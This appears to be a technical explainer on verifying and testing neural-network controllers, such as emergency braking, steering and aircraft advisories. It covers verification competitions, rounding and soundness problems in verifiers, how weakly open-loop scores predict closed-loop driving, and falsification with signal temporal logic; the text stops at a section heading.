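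A safety certificate can cover all future time, whereas a step-by-step proof covers only a fixed period. Engineers train a second network B, which assigns a number to every state. A verifier then tries to prove that every state with B ≥ 0 is safe, and that one step of the system never leads from such a state to one with B < 0. If it succeeds, a system that starts with B ≥ 0 remains safe forever. The hard part is finding a suitable B. VNN-COMP includes queries of this kind, with the physics and the controller built into the network. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12, six with proofs and six with counterexamples, on tasks with two to six state variables.

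### ARCH-COMP 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools. The controllers have at most 12 inputs, five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, so they are much smaller than many networks in VNN-COMP.

In one benchmark, which resembles the brake, a cruise controller follows a car that suddenly slows down, and the specification requires a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved that the controller meets this requirement, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. But the controller receives the exact distance and speeds instead of a camera image. The proof also covers only a narrow range of situations, in which the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second and the car ahead slows in one particular way.

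Computing times vary widely between tools. In the quadrotor benchmark, a controller has to bring a small aircraft with four rotors to a given height and keep it there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller does this. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, split the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds, almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

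No tool could verify the full spacecraft docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches another. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only one in the competition with a nonlinear formula. The margin is also very small. At one corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation of 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach verified the benchmark with the range of starting speeds halved.

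Frequent control steps also make verification harder. One controller balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved the specification only with each of the four starting ranges reduced to 40% of its original width, and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

Training also affects verification time. In a navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states to make it more robust.

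Katz and colleagues had left open whether aircraft that follow their networks' advice stay apart. ARCH-COMP includes a version of this question for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the specification requires at least 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice allows, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst allowed acceleration, the advice also fails at 22.5. (The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from crossing paths when the ten seconds end, so a violation isn't a collision.)

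Small changes in how a system is modelled can reverse the verification result. The tool immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, but the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals. For a controller that swings a pendulum upright, the other three tools proved the specification and immrax found a violation. All four results may be correct, because immrax analysed a different system.

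The tools proved and refuted almost the same specifications as in 2025, when the organisers used the same 12 benchmarks. JuliaReach became much faster, though, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

### A camera in the loop

None of the ARCH-COMP controllers uses a camera. Verifying one that does requires a description of which images the camera could produce in each state of the system, and nobody has an equation for this. A camera can produce countless different images of a pedestrian at the same distance, depending on clothing, weather and everything else in view.

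Replacing the possible images with a range for each pixel does not work well, because the verifier must check every combination of values within the ranges, including many that no camera position could produce. The MetaRoom benchmark, which contains indoor scenes of 32 by 56 pixels, uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 queries, but the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at city speeds travels more than a metre in 0.1 seconds.

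A common workaround replaces the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images from a few numbers. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a controller uses a camera to keep an aircraft in the middle of a taxiway. The generative model takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. The verifier treats the two networks as one network with four inputs, so it can split the input region instead of considering separate changes to every pixel.

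The queries test whether the combined network stays within a stated margin of a simple linear model. If it does, a closed-loop verifier can use the linear model and the margin in place of both networks. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 queries and refuted the other.

A second benchmark is more like the brake. A generative model draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay within a range slightly wider than the range of true distances. The models have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools settled all 21 queries. In 12 of the queries, the tools found an image for which the estimate falls outside the permitted range.

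Proving a property for all possible camera images is impossible, so this method proves it only for images that a generative model can produce. If the model's training images contained no snow, it will probably never generate snow, and the proof won't apply to snowy roads. The model may also leave out details that would confuse the real network. A verifier can't show that the generated images are similar enough to real ones, so engineers need separate evidence for that, some of which can come from testing.

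### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program, and it may contain bugs or make rounding errors. Computers usually store a network's numbers with about seven significant digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In this format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1,

because the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000. A network adds up thousands of products for each neuron, and different processors may add them in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is very close to the limit in the specification.

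Rounding can produce a false proof. For example, a verifier might calculate an upper limit of 2.4999999 for an output that must stay below 2.5, when the correct limit is 2.5000001. The verifier can guard against this by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not make this claim for graphics processors, which perform most of the computation in large proofs.

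Counterexamples have the same problem. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found that some inputs violated the specification on one machine but satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The strict scoring required each counterexample to violate the specification on the organisers' machine, and the tolerant scoring ignored differences of up to a millionth. In the regular track, 62 answers were counted as wrong under the strict scoring and 495 under the tolerant one. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no answers counted as wrong under either scoring.

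Neither scoring method is reliable. Tolerant scoring slightly relaxes the specification, so it can count a correct proof as wrong. Strict scoring missed errors on a benchmark called SoundnessBench, which contains a network and 50 specifications. Each specification has a counterexample that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, so any claimed proof on the benchmark probably indicates a bug. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18. Strict scoring awarded points for all 30, while tolerant scoring counted them all as wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had proposed the benchmark.

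Another benchmark tests verifiers with the kind of encoding used to prove that verification is NP-hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester translated 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, half satisfiable and half not, so the correct answers are known in advance. Three tools solved all 100. The formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for modern 3-SAT solvers.

SobolBox did worst on this benchmark, with 10 correct answers and 33 wrong ones. It evaluates the network at evenly spread points, then searches nearby for the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds satisfies the specification, it reports the specification as proven. This is testing, and it fails for the same reason as the 101 tests of the made-up network N(x) in the first section. SobolBox's developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the tolerant scoring, 437 of its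 answers counted as wrong. On the text-classification benchmark, it got credit for 795 proofs under the strict scoring, but at most 433 of the 1,080 specifications could be true, because α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to the other 647.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification's input constraints exactly, and the organisers check the output by running the network with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same query and both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on details of the calculation.

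The larger problem is that a tool usually loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If the counterexample is hard to find, or no other tool settles the query, nobody notices the error. Vibecheck's second place suggests that the organisers found few mistakes in its results, since the penalty for each is 150 points. But this is weak evidence that its proofs are correct, and correctness will be a bigger concern if AI systems write more of these tools.

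### Proofs that another program can check

Users would not have to trust the verifier if it output a proof certificate, a written proof that a much simpler program can check. Solvers for 3-SAT formulas already produce certificates when they report that a formula has no solution.

The small network from the section on how verifiers work shows what a certificate might contain. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the specification is y ≤ 2.5. The certificate lists the three cases and gives the numbers needed to combine the known limits in each:

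- **h₁ off:** y ≤ 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1. Take 0.5 times x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.5 times −x₂ ≤ 1 to get y ≤ 2.
- **Both on:** y = 2x₁. Take 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 to get y ≤ 2.
- **h₁ on, h₂ off:** y = x₁ + x₂. Add x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 to get y ≤ 2.

The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each formula follows from the network, and that the sums are right. It doesn't need information about how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers. It can use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, which takes longer but removes rounding errors from the proof. If a bug in the verifier produces a bad certificate, the checker will reject it.

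The main obstacle is the size of the certificate, because it has to account for every case in the proof, and some true properties probably have no short certificate. A proof in exact arithmetic also ignores rounding in the car's computer, so it needs an extra margin for that error.

Kaulen and colleagues cite three recent papers on producing certificates for neural networks and describe requiring such certificates in VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal. The 2026 rules require a tool to supply a counterexample when it claims a violation, but not to supply the proof when it claims to have one.

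## Why a component's test score does not predict the system's behaviour

A proof of local robustness does not show that a network can recognise pedestrians. Researchers prove local robustness, a weaker property, because nobody can write a formula that is true of every image containing a pedestrian and false of all others. The formula would have to accept a man behind an umbrella and a child half hidden by a bus, but reject a poster of a pedestrian.

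Seshia and colleagues suggest giving up on such formulas. They argue that a formal specification of the network may be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the whole system, or at least some part of it whose behaviour they can state precisely. For the brake, this means the minimum-distance rule Φ, here set at 5 metres:

d(t) ≥ 5 at every time t when the car is moving,

where d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest object ahead. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, use a similar requirement with a distance of 2 metres.

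But a requirement about distances doesn't specify which images the network has to get right. Developers therefore still score networks on labelled recordings and hope that a good score means a safe car. Researchers have tested this assumption several times on driving networks and found little support for it.

### Which errors matter

A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where a is its deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s², that is 400/16 = 25 metres. To stop 5 metres short of an obstacle, the car has to start braking 30 metres from it.

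Suppose the car also has a radar, which measures distances but can't tell a person from a drain cover. The controller brakes fully when the radar reports something within 30 metres and the network reports an obstacle. A man is standing in the road, and the developers test two networks on 60 photographs of him, one taken at each metre from 60 down to 1.

- Network A misses him from 60 to 41 metres and detects him from 40 metres onwards.
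- Network B detects him from 60 to 36 metres, misses him from 35 to 16 metres, and detects him again from 15 metres.

Each network is wrong on 20 of the 60 photographs. With network A, the car starts braking at 30 metres and stops 5 metres from the man. With network B, it starts braking at 15 metres and hits him at √(400 − 2·8·15), or about 13 metres per second. If B failed to detect him only from 35 to 21 metres, it would score better than A, but the car would still hit him at about 9 metres per second.

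An error's effect also depends on the car's speed and controller. At 30 metres per second, the car would have to start braking at 61 metres, and A's error, which was harmless at the original speed, would cause a collision. B would be safe at the original speed if the controller treated an obstacle as still present for two seconds after the last detection, because B detects the man again after about 1.2 seconds. The photographs don't show the car's speed or controller, so a score based on them alone cannot reflect these effects.

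Dreossi and colleagues found both harmless and dangerous classification errors in a simulated emergency braking system. They generated road images that varied the lighting and another car's distance and sideways position, then gave them to a widely used image classifier. In one misclassified image, the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough for the error to lead to a safety violation. An ordinary accuracy score would count the two errors equally.

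### How small errors grow

In a closed loop, an error can also change the images that follow. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, and suppose that a steering network moves the car at each step according to

next x = kx + b.

The constant b is the error that the network makes when the car is in the centre, and k describes how it responds when the car is not. Take b = 0.1, which is an error of 10 centimetres per step:

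- If k = 0.5, the network corrects half of any deviation at each step, and the car settles 0.2 metres from the centre.
- If k = 1, the network corrects nothing, and the car is 1 metre off after ten steps.
- If k = 1.2, the network steers further away from the centre, and the car is 2.6 metres off after ten steps.

Developers usually record test data while a competent person drives, so x is close to zero in almost every image. The test therefore measures b, which is the same for all three networks. Whether the car stays on the road depends mainly on k, and estimating k requires images taken from positions that a competent driver rarely reaches.

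An average absolute error also ignores direction. Two networks that are each wrong by 1 degree on every image have the same average, but they can steer a car differently. If the error alternates between left and right from one image to the next, the car weaves by a few centimetres. If the error is always to the left, a car at 20 metres per second drifts 35 centimetres every second until something corrects it.

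### Comparing steering error with driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues measured how well open-loop scores predict driving. They trained 45 steering networks that differed in depth, training method and amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours). They tested the networks in the CARLA driving simulator, with an automated expert controlling the throttle and brake.

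Each network received an open-loop score, its mean squared steering error on recorded expert driving, and a closed-loop score, the share of 25 trips that it completed. The main results come from a town and weather that the training data did not include. Among the half of the networks with the lowest steering error, the correlation between the two scores was 0.39, ignoring its sign. A straight-line relationship with steering error therefore accounted for only about 15% of the variation in trips completed. Leaving out the weaker half probably lowered the correlation, but developers usually have to choose between networks that all score fairly well.

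Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. In another comparison, made in the town used for training, increasing the training data from 5 to 25 hours raised both the squared error, from 0.0005 to 0.0007, and the share of trips completed, from 60% to 76%.

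Codevilla and colleagues also used the scores as a developer would, to choose between networks. They varied one setting at a time, such as the number of layers, and checked whether the network with the lowest squared error also drove best. It did so in 6 of 12 comparisons. Each comparison had only two to four options, so random guessing would have picked the best network four or five times.

Codevilla and colleagues improved the correlation most by adding test images from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, which raised it to 0.77. These images resemble what the front camera would record if the car were pointing the wrong way, so they provide some information about k. Changing the error measure to count only how often the network confused left, straight and right also helped, giving a correlation of 0.65 even with the front camera alone. Weighting errors by speed or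 summing them over several steps, two plausible ways to account for drift, did no better than the plain absolute error.

Closed-loop scores don't fully agree with each other either. The average share of each trip that a network completed correlated at only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. Someone therefore still has to decide what counts as good driving in a system-level test.

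### Opposite verdicts on the same scenario

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, looked at individual scenarios instead of correlations across many networks. They tested two publicly available steering networks on 50 scenarios generated in a commercial driving simulator. They ran each network on a sequence of simulated images labelled with the correct steering angles for the open-loop test, then let it steer for the closed-loop test.

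A network passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane's centre. It passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues chose the 2.5-degree limit by assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and 22.5 · sin 2.5° is about 1 metre.

The two tests had opposite results in 44% of the scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every such case, the network passed the open-loop test but failed when it steered the car. In one scenario, its error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

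The same team extended the experiment to three networks and 90 scenarios. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, report disagreement in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios. Adding up the results for all three networks gives:

| | Car stayed near the centre | Car strayed too far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the open-loop test | 44 | 150 | 194 |
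| Failed the open-loop test | 2 | 74 | 76 |

The cars strayed too far in 224 of the 270 runs (83%), and in 77% of the runs in which the network had passed the open-loop test. Passing was therefore very weak evidence that a network could keep the car in its lane. Failing was more informative, since the car strayed in 74 of the 76 runs in which the network had failed. In the other two, the cars came close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues say that they would have drifted further on a longer road.

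These percentages shouldn't be applied to cars on sale today. The networks' developers had used real videos, and the test video showed only sunny weather, while the simulated scenarios included snow, rain and fog. The open-loop limit is also generous, because a car going faster than 30 km/h drifts further in the same time. Ul Haq and colleagues say halving the limit would change the counts but not the conclusion. The rank correlation between steering error and drift, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

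If developers knew when the two tests agree, they could skip the simulation in those cases. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules that would predict agreement from 32 features of a scenario, such as the weather and the shape of the road. Their best rule was right 71% of the time, which is too unreliable to justify skipping safety tests. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed 95% of the time for one network but agreed slightly more than half the time for another, because that network performed badly on curves in both tests.

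### An old rule against new networks

A steering network computes an angle from an image, while a planner works at a higher level, taking the positions of the car and its surroundings and computing a path for the next few seconds. nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving, gives planners an open-loop score for how closely the planned path matches the human driver's, and a closed-loop score for progress and collisions in simulation.

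*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed-loop tests. The benchmark's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), reports a similar result. Learned planners did very well in open-loop tests, where the task is mostly to predict what a human driver would do. In closed-loop tests, they encountered situations missing from their training data, and a simple rule for following the car ahead scored highest.

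The rule may have done well partly because similar rules controlled the other cars in the simulation, so their driving matched its assumptions. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges this possibility. The result is therefore better evidence that open-loop scores can mislead than that old rules are safer in real traffic.

### Better open-loop scores

The steering networks in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier, and test scores might predict driving better for newer ones. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a more modern driving network, some of which used a laser scanner as well as a camera. The networks drove 36 simulated routes, about 1.5 kilometres long on average, with traffic and traffic lights. Unlike Codevilla's networks, they also controlled speed. The closed-loop score was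 the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

The measure that counts confusions between left, straight and right had a correlation of only 0.22 with the new driving score, while the best existing open-loop measure reached 0.61. The confusion measure had a higher correlation, 0.65, in the earlier study, but that was with trips completed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

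Aich and colleagues suggest that the average error is a poor guide because recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful. They cite an earlier study in which a model with no camera input scored competitively on an open-loop leaderboard. Continuing much as before is nearly right most of the time, so a planner can score well without responding to the road.

Aich and colleagues give more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on each image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and measure how much its outputs vary. This raised the correlation to 0.69. Measuring the disagreement between several separately trained networks instead raised it to 0.80, but took more computation. The method includes weights that they tuned, so it may do somewhat worse on other kinds of network.

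Aich and colleagues also tested the idea on small physical vehicles. In short indoor trials with traffic lights and moving toys, the new measure had the highest correlation with every driving score. On longer drives along a pedestrian walkway, the results were mixed, and the plain average error predicted the overall driving score better. They have not yet tried the method on full-sized cars.

A correlation of 0.69 is high enough to help a developer decide which of 82 networks to try in a simulator first, but it leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. A correlation across many networks also does not show that any particular one is safe.

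Another approach is to run a short simulation from each recorded scene and check the planned path for collisions. In NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark that does this, the other road users don't react to the car being tested. A car that pulls out too early may therefore seem safe because the recorded driver behind was already slowing down. Aich and colleagues say that earlier work found NAVSIM's score a better guide to closed-loop driving than the usual measure, which is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. In their own simulations, where other cars do react, the score was a worse guide than their uncertainty-weighted measure.

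### What component tests are good for

Testing the network separately is still useful. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares such tests to unit tests, which check one part of a program on its own. Programmers use unit tests even though a program can pass them all and still crash.

Component tests are much faster than simulations of the whole system. The experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues took about 350 hours of simulation for just over 700 scenarios, or half an hour each. Suppose that one in 10,000 random simulated drives includes a wheelchair user, and that the network fails to detect 30% of wheelchair users. On average, it would take about 33,000 drives, or nearly two years of simulation on one computer, to find the first such failure. If the developers tested the network on 1,000 photographs of wheelchair users instead, they would find about 300 failures in an afternoon. They could also add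 wheelchair users to the simulation deliberately, but only if someone had thought of it and built the model.

Closed-loop tests can also miss a fault that does no harm under the test conditions. In the braking example, every run at 20 metres per second with network A ends safely. If the manufacturer later approves the car for 30 metres per second, those runs provide very little evidence about safety at the new speed. The component test showed that A misses people more than 40 metres away, which remains useful to know when the brakes, the controller or the speed limit changes.

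Component tests also help engineers find the cause of a failure. After a simulated collision, they can replace the network with a perfect detector, since the simulator knows where every object is, and run the scenario again. If the car now stops in time, the network's errors contributed to the collision. Seshia and colleagues recommend this kind of counterfactual reasoning, in which engineers work out what would have happened if one part had behaved differently. It doesn't always identify a single cause. Replacing network B prevents the collision with the man in the road, but so does giving the controller a two-second memory.

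Failing a component test is not always a reason to reject a network. In Ul Haq's experiments, a large average error almost always meant the car would stray, but Codevilla and colleagues found that a network with a relatively high error may drive well. The difference probably comes from where the errors occur and whether the network corrects them, which an average doesn't measure.

A more useful component test starts from the requirement for the whole car. At 20 metres per second, the network has to detect the man from 30 metres away until the car stops, 5 metres from him. On the 26 photographs taken in that range, network A makes no mistakes and network B makes 15, so this score distinguishes the safe network from the dangerous one. The range is easy to calculate for one man standing still on a straight road. In traffic, where other road users move and react to the car, engineers usually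 have to run the closed loop to find out which errors matter.

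## Searching closed-loop simulations for violations of a formal requirement

A closed-loop simulation can show whether a network's error leads to a collision, but each run covers only one scenario and may take half an hour. Most falsifiers, which search for a run that violates the requirement, therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario. This requires measuring how close each run came to a violation.

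### From a requirement to a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004. For a car driving towards a man in the road, the brake's distance rule becomes

always (gap > 5),

where the gap is in metres.

A program can check a recorded run against this formula and report a pass or a fail. It can also compute a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with local robustness.) The standard rules, as given by Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work as follows:

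- The value of "gap > 5" at any moment is the gap minus 5.
- The value of "not A" is the value of A with its sign reversed.
- The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, because both conditions have to hold.
- The value of "always A" is the smallest value that A takes during the run, because one bad moment is enough to violate it.

The rules for other operators follow from these. "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)", so its value is the larger of the values of A and B. Similarly, the value of "eventually A" is the largest value that A takes during the run.

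For the brake, the robustness value is therefore the smallest gap minus 5. Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes fully as soon as the network detects the man, so that it stops 25 metres later:

- If the network detects him at 40 metres, the car stops 15 metres away and the value is +10.
- If it detects him at 31 metres, the car stops 6 metres away and the value is +1.
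- If it detects him at 28 metres, the car stops 3 metres away and the value is −2.

A run with a robustness value of +1 satisfies the requirement but nearly violates it, so the falsifier can try similar scenarios to find a violation. A pass-or-fail check would give this run the same result as one with a value of +10.

### The search loop

Falsification turns the search for a violation into the problem of making the robustness value as small as possible. It has five steps:

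1. Engineers write the requirement in STL.
2. They describe a scenario and choose which of its parameters can vary, and how far. For the brake, these could be the man's walking speed, the height of the sun and the brightness of his coat.
3. The falsifier picks a value for each parameter, and the simulator runs the scenario with the network and controller in the loop.
4. A program called a monitor computes the robustness value of the recorded run.
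5. If the value is negative, the falsifier stops and returns the run as a counterexample. Otherwise an optimiser uses the results so far to choose new parameters, and the program goes back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Some inputs, such as the position of a pedal, change during a run, and a pedal can move in infinitely many ways over 50 seconds. Falsifiers therefore usually search over a few control points and fill in the values between them. In a common benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the throttle with seven control points and the brake with three, so each run depends on ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6, a value of about +0.4. Full throttle at all seven brings it to 120.2, which violates the requirement.

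### Choosing the next run

The simplest method is to choose every parameter at random and ignore earlier results. The search can't get stuck in one region, but it is slow when few scenarios fail. Suppose the car exceeds 120 only if six particular numbers out of the ten each fall within a certain 5% of their range. Only about one random run in 64 million would then find the violation.

Bayesian optimisation is designed to find low robustness values in few runs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the robustness value for untried parameters and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs a scenario with a low predicted value, a large uncertainty or both. If the brake has performed worse as the sun got lower, and no run has had the sun below 10 degrees, the optimiser will probably try 5 degrees next. This works well when there are only a few parameters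 and each simulation takes a lot of computation. It works less well with dozens of parameters, because a limited number of runs leaves most of the space unexplored. The model also usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar values, so the search may miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of parameters.

Evolutionary search works with a group of scenarios. It might begin with 50 random runs, keep the ten with the lowest values, and create the next 50 by mixing their parameters and making small random changes. It doesn't need a smooth statistical model, but at half an hour per run, each generation of 50 takes about a day on one computer. The scenarios also tend to become alike. If they all come to have a low sun, where the value falls to +1 but no further, the search may never reach a violation that occurs at night. Simulated annealing, which changes one scenario at a time,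 reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a change that raises the value.

All these guided methods work poorly when many different runs have the same robustness value. Suppose the brake does not respond to the network until a radar reports something within 35 metres. Every run in which the network detects the man at 35 metres or more then has a value of exactly +5, so the optimiser cannot use the value to distinguish detection at 60 metres from detection only just in time.

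A requirement that mixes different units causes a similar problem. One requirement in the gearbox benchmark says that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay at or below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A or B", so the value is the larger of

highest engine speed − 3,000 and 35 − highest early car speed.

A run that reaches 4,000 revolutions and a speed of 30 has a value of 1,000. Raising the speed to 34 brings the run closer to breaking the speed limit but leaves the value at 1,000. The falsifier ForeSee deals with this by scoring only selected parts of the formula and treating the others as true or false.

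### How much guidance helps

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared methods on 21 requirements from the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, using results from the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

Random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts for 12 requirements, in some attempts for three, and in none for six, including the speed limit of 120. For every requirement, the best specialised tool found one in all ten attempts, and for 20 of the 21 that tool was FReaK. FReaK fits a simpler mathematical model to the runs so far, computes the model's reachable set, and uses that set to choose an input that should lead to a violation. It found a violation of the speed limit after 4.8 simulations on average. On one of the requirements that combine engine speed and car speed, it needed 6.2 simulations,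 while random sampling needed 251.

Guided search doesn't always find violations faster than random sampling. For one requirement about a line of cars following each other, random sampling needed 28.5 simulations on average to find a violation, and the best specialised tool needed 31.4. Random sampling is therefore a sensible first step, especially as it is easy to run on many computers at once.

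Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested a new kind of optimiser, a language model that reads the requirement and the results of recent runs and proposes the next input. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the method ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. A smaller model given only numbered inputs and robustness values needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a violation of the speed limit. The average fell to 1.4 when the model was also given the requirement and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed".

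For six requirements, the method found a violation on its first simulation in every attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, but that explanation doesn't fit all six. For one requirement on a neural-network controller, the smaller model did just as well when it saw only numbered inputs and their ranges. The violating input in that case is probably a simple one that a conventional optimiser could also try first. The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

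The language model found no violations of four of the requirements, though it had only 100 simulations per attempt. Two of these requirements concern the car's gear, which is a whole number, so the robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. Each step with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds on the gearbox benchmark, so using the model is worthwhile only if simulations are slow.

### Searching only where the network matters

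None of these 21 requirements involves a camera. A camera adds far more inputs than an optimiser can search. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) narrows the search by first finding the scenarios in which the network's output affects whether the system meets the requirement.

One method simulates the system in two versions, replacing the real network with a perfect classifier in one and a classifier that is always wrong in the other. Neither version needs images, so the search covers only a few parameters, such as speed and distance.

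For example, suppose a man is standing 60 metres ahead, the car brakes at 8 m/s², and a radar applies the brakes at 30 metres if the network has missed him. With a perfect classifier, the car has 60 metres to stop, so it avoids him at speeds up to √(2·8·60), or about 31 m/s. With the always-wrong classifier, it has only 30 metres, and the limit falls to about 22 m/s. Below 22 m/s, the car is safe whatever the network does. Above 31 m/s, it hits him even if the network makes no mistakes, so better training can't solve the problem. The network's accuracy affects the outcome only between 22 and 31 m/s, which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty.

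A second program, the machine-learning analyser, then looks for images from this region that the network gets wrong, varying a few meaningful features instead of individual pixels. The falsifier runs the full system with the real network on the scenarios that match those images to find which errors cause a violation. If none do, the falsifier updates the region and the process can repeat.

Dreossi and colleagues searched for violations in a simulated emergency braking system whose radar had a range of 30 metres. Beyond that range, the system relied on a camera and the image classifier AlexNet. The car started at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle, and the requirement was that the distance between them stay above zero. The analyser generated images of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. It tested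 AlexNet on 1,000 combinations of these values and estimated the network's answers for combinations in between. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data included too few of them.

Some of these errors caused collisions in the full simulation and others didn't:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
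| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |

By the rules above, the value is the smallest distance in metres, so −24.60 apparently means that the simulated car drove through the vehicle and continued for another 24.6 metres. Dreossi and colleagues repeated the run at 27 miles per hour with the vehicle moved to one side, where AlexNet could detect it, and the value rose from −23.86 to 9.09. This is good evidence that the missed detection caused the collision.

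They also found an image that another classifier, Inception-v3, got wrong at a distance of about 5 metres. The error made no difference, because the system uses the radar at that distance.

In a second experiment, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows, using a network that classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues skipped the perfect and always-wrong versions of the network this time. They varied the cow's position and direction and the amount of red in the image, and most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision with the cow.

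The method can miss violations because a network that is right at some moments and wrong at others can be worse than one that is always wrong. Suppose a car steers around an obstacle when the network detects one, and otherwise relies on the radar to brake. The car might be safe whether the network is always right or always wrong, but a car that starts to steer around the obstacle and then turns back might hit it. The search would miss this collision because the region of uncertainty leaves out any scenario that is safe in both cases. Dreossi and colleagues also estimate the region by sampling, and they say that one can't expect to prove such systems correct.

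### Scenic and VerifAI

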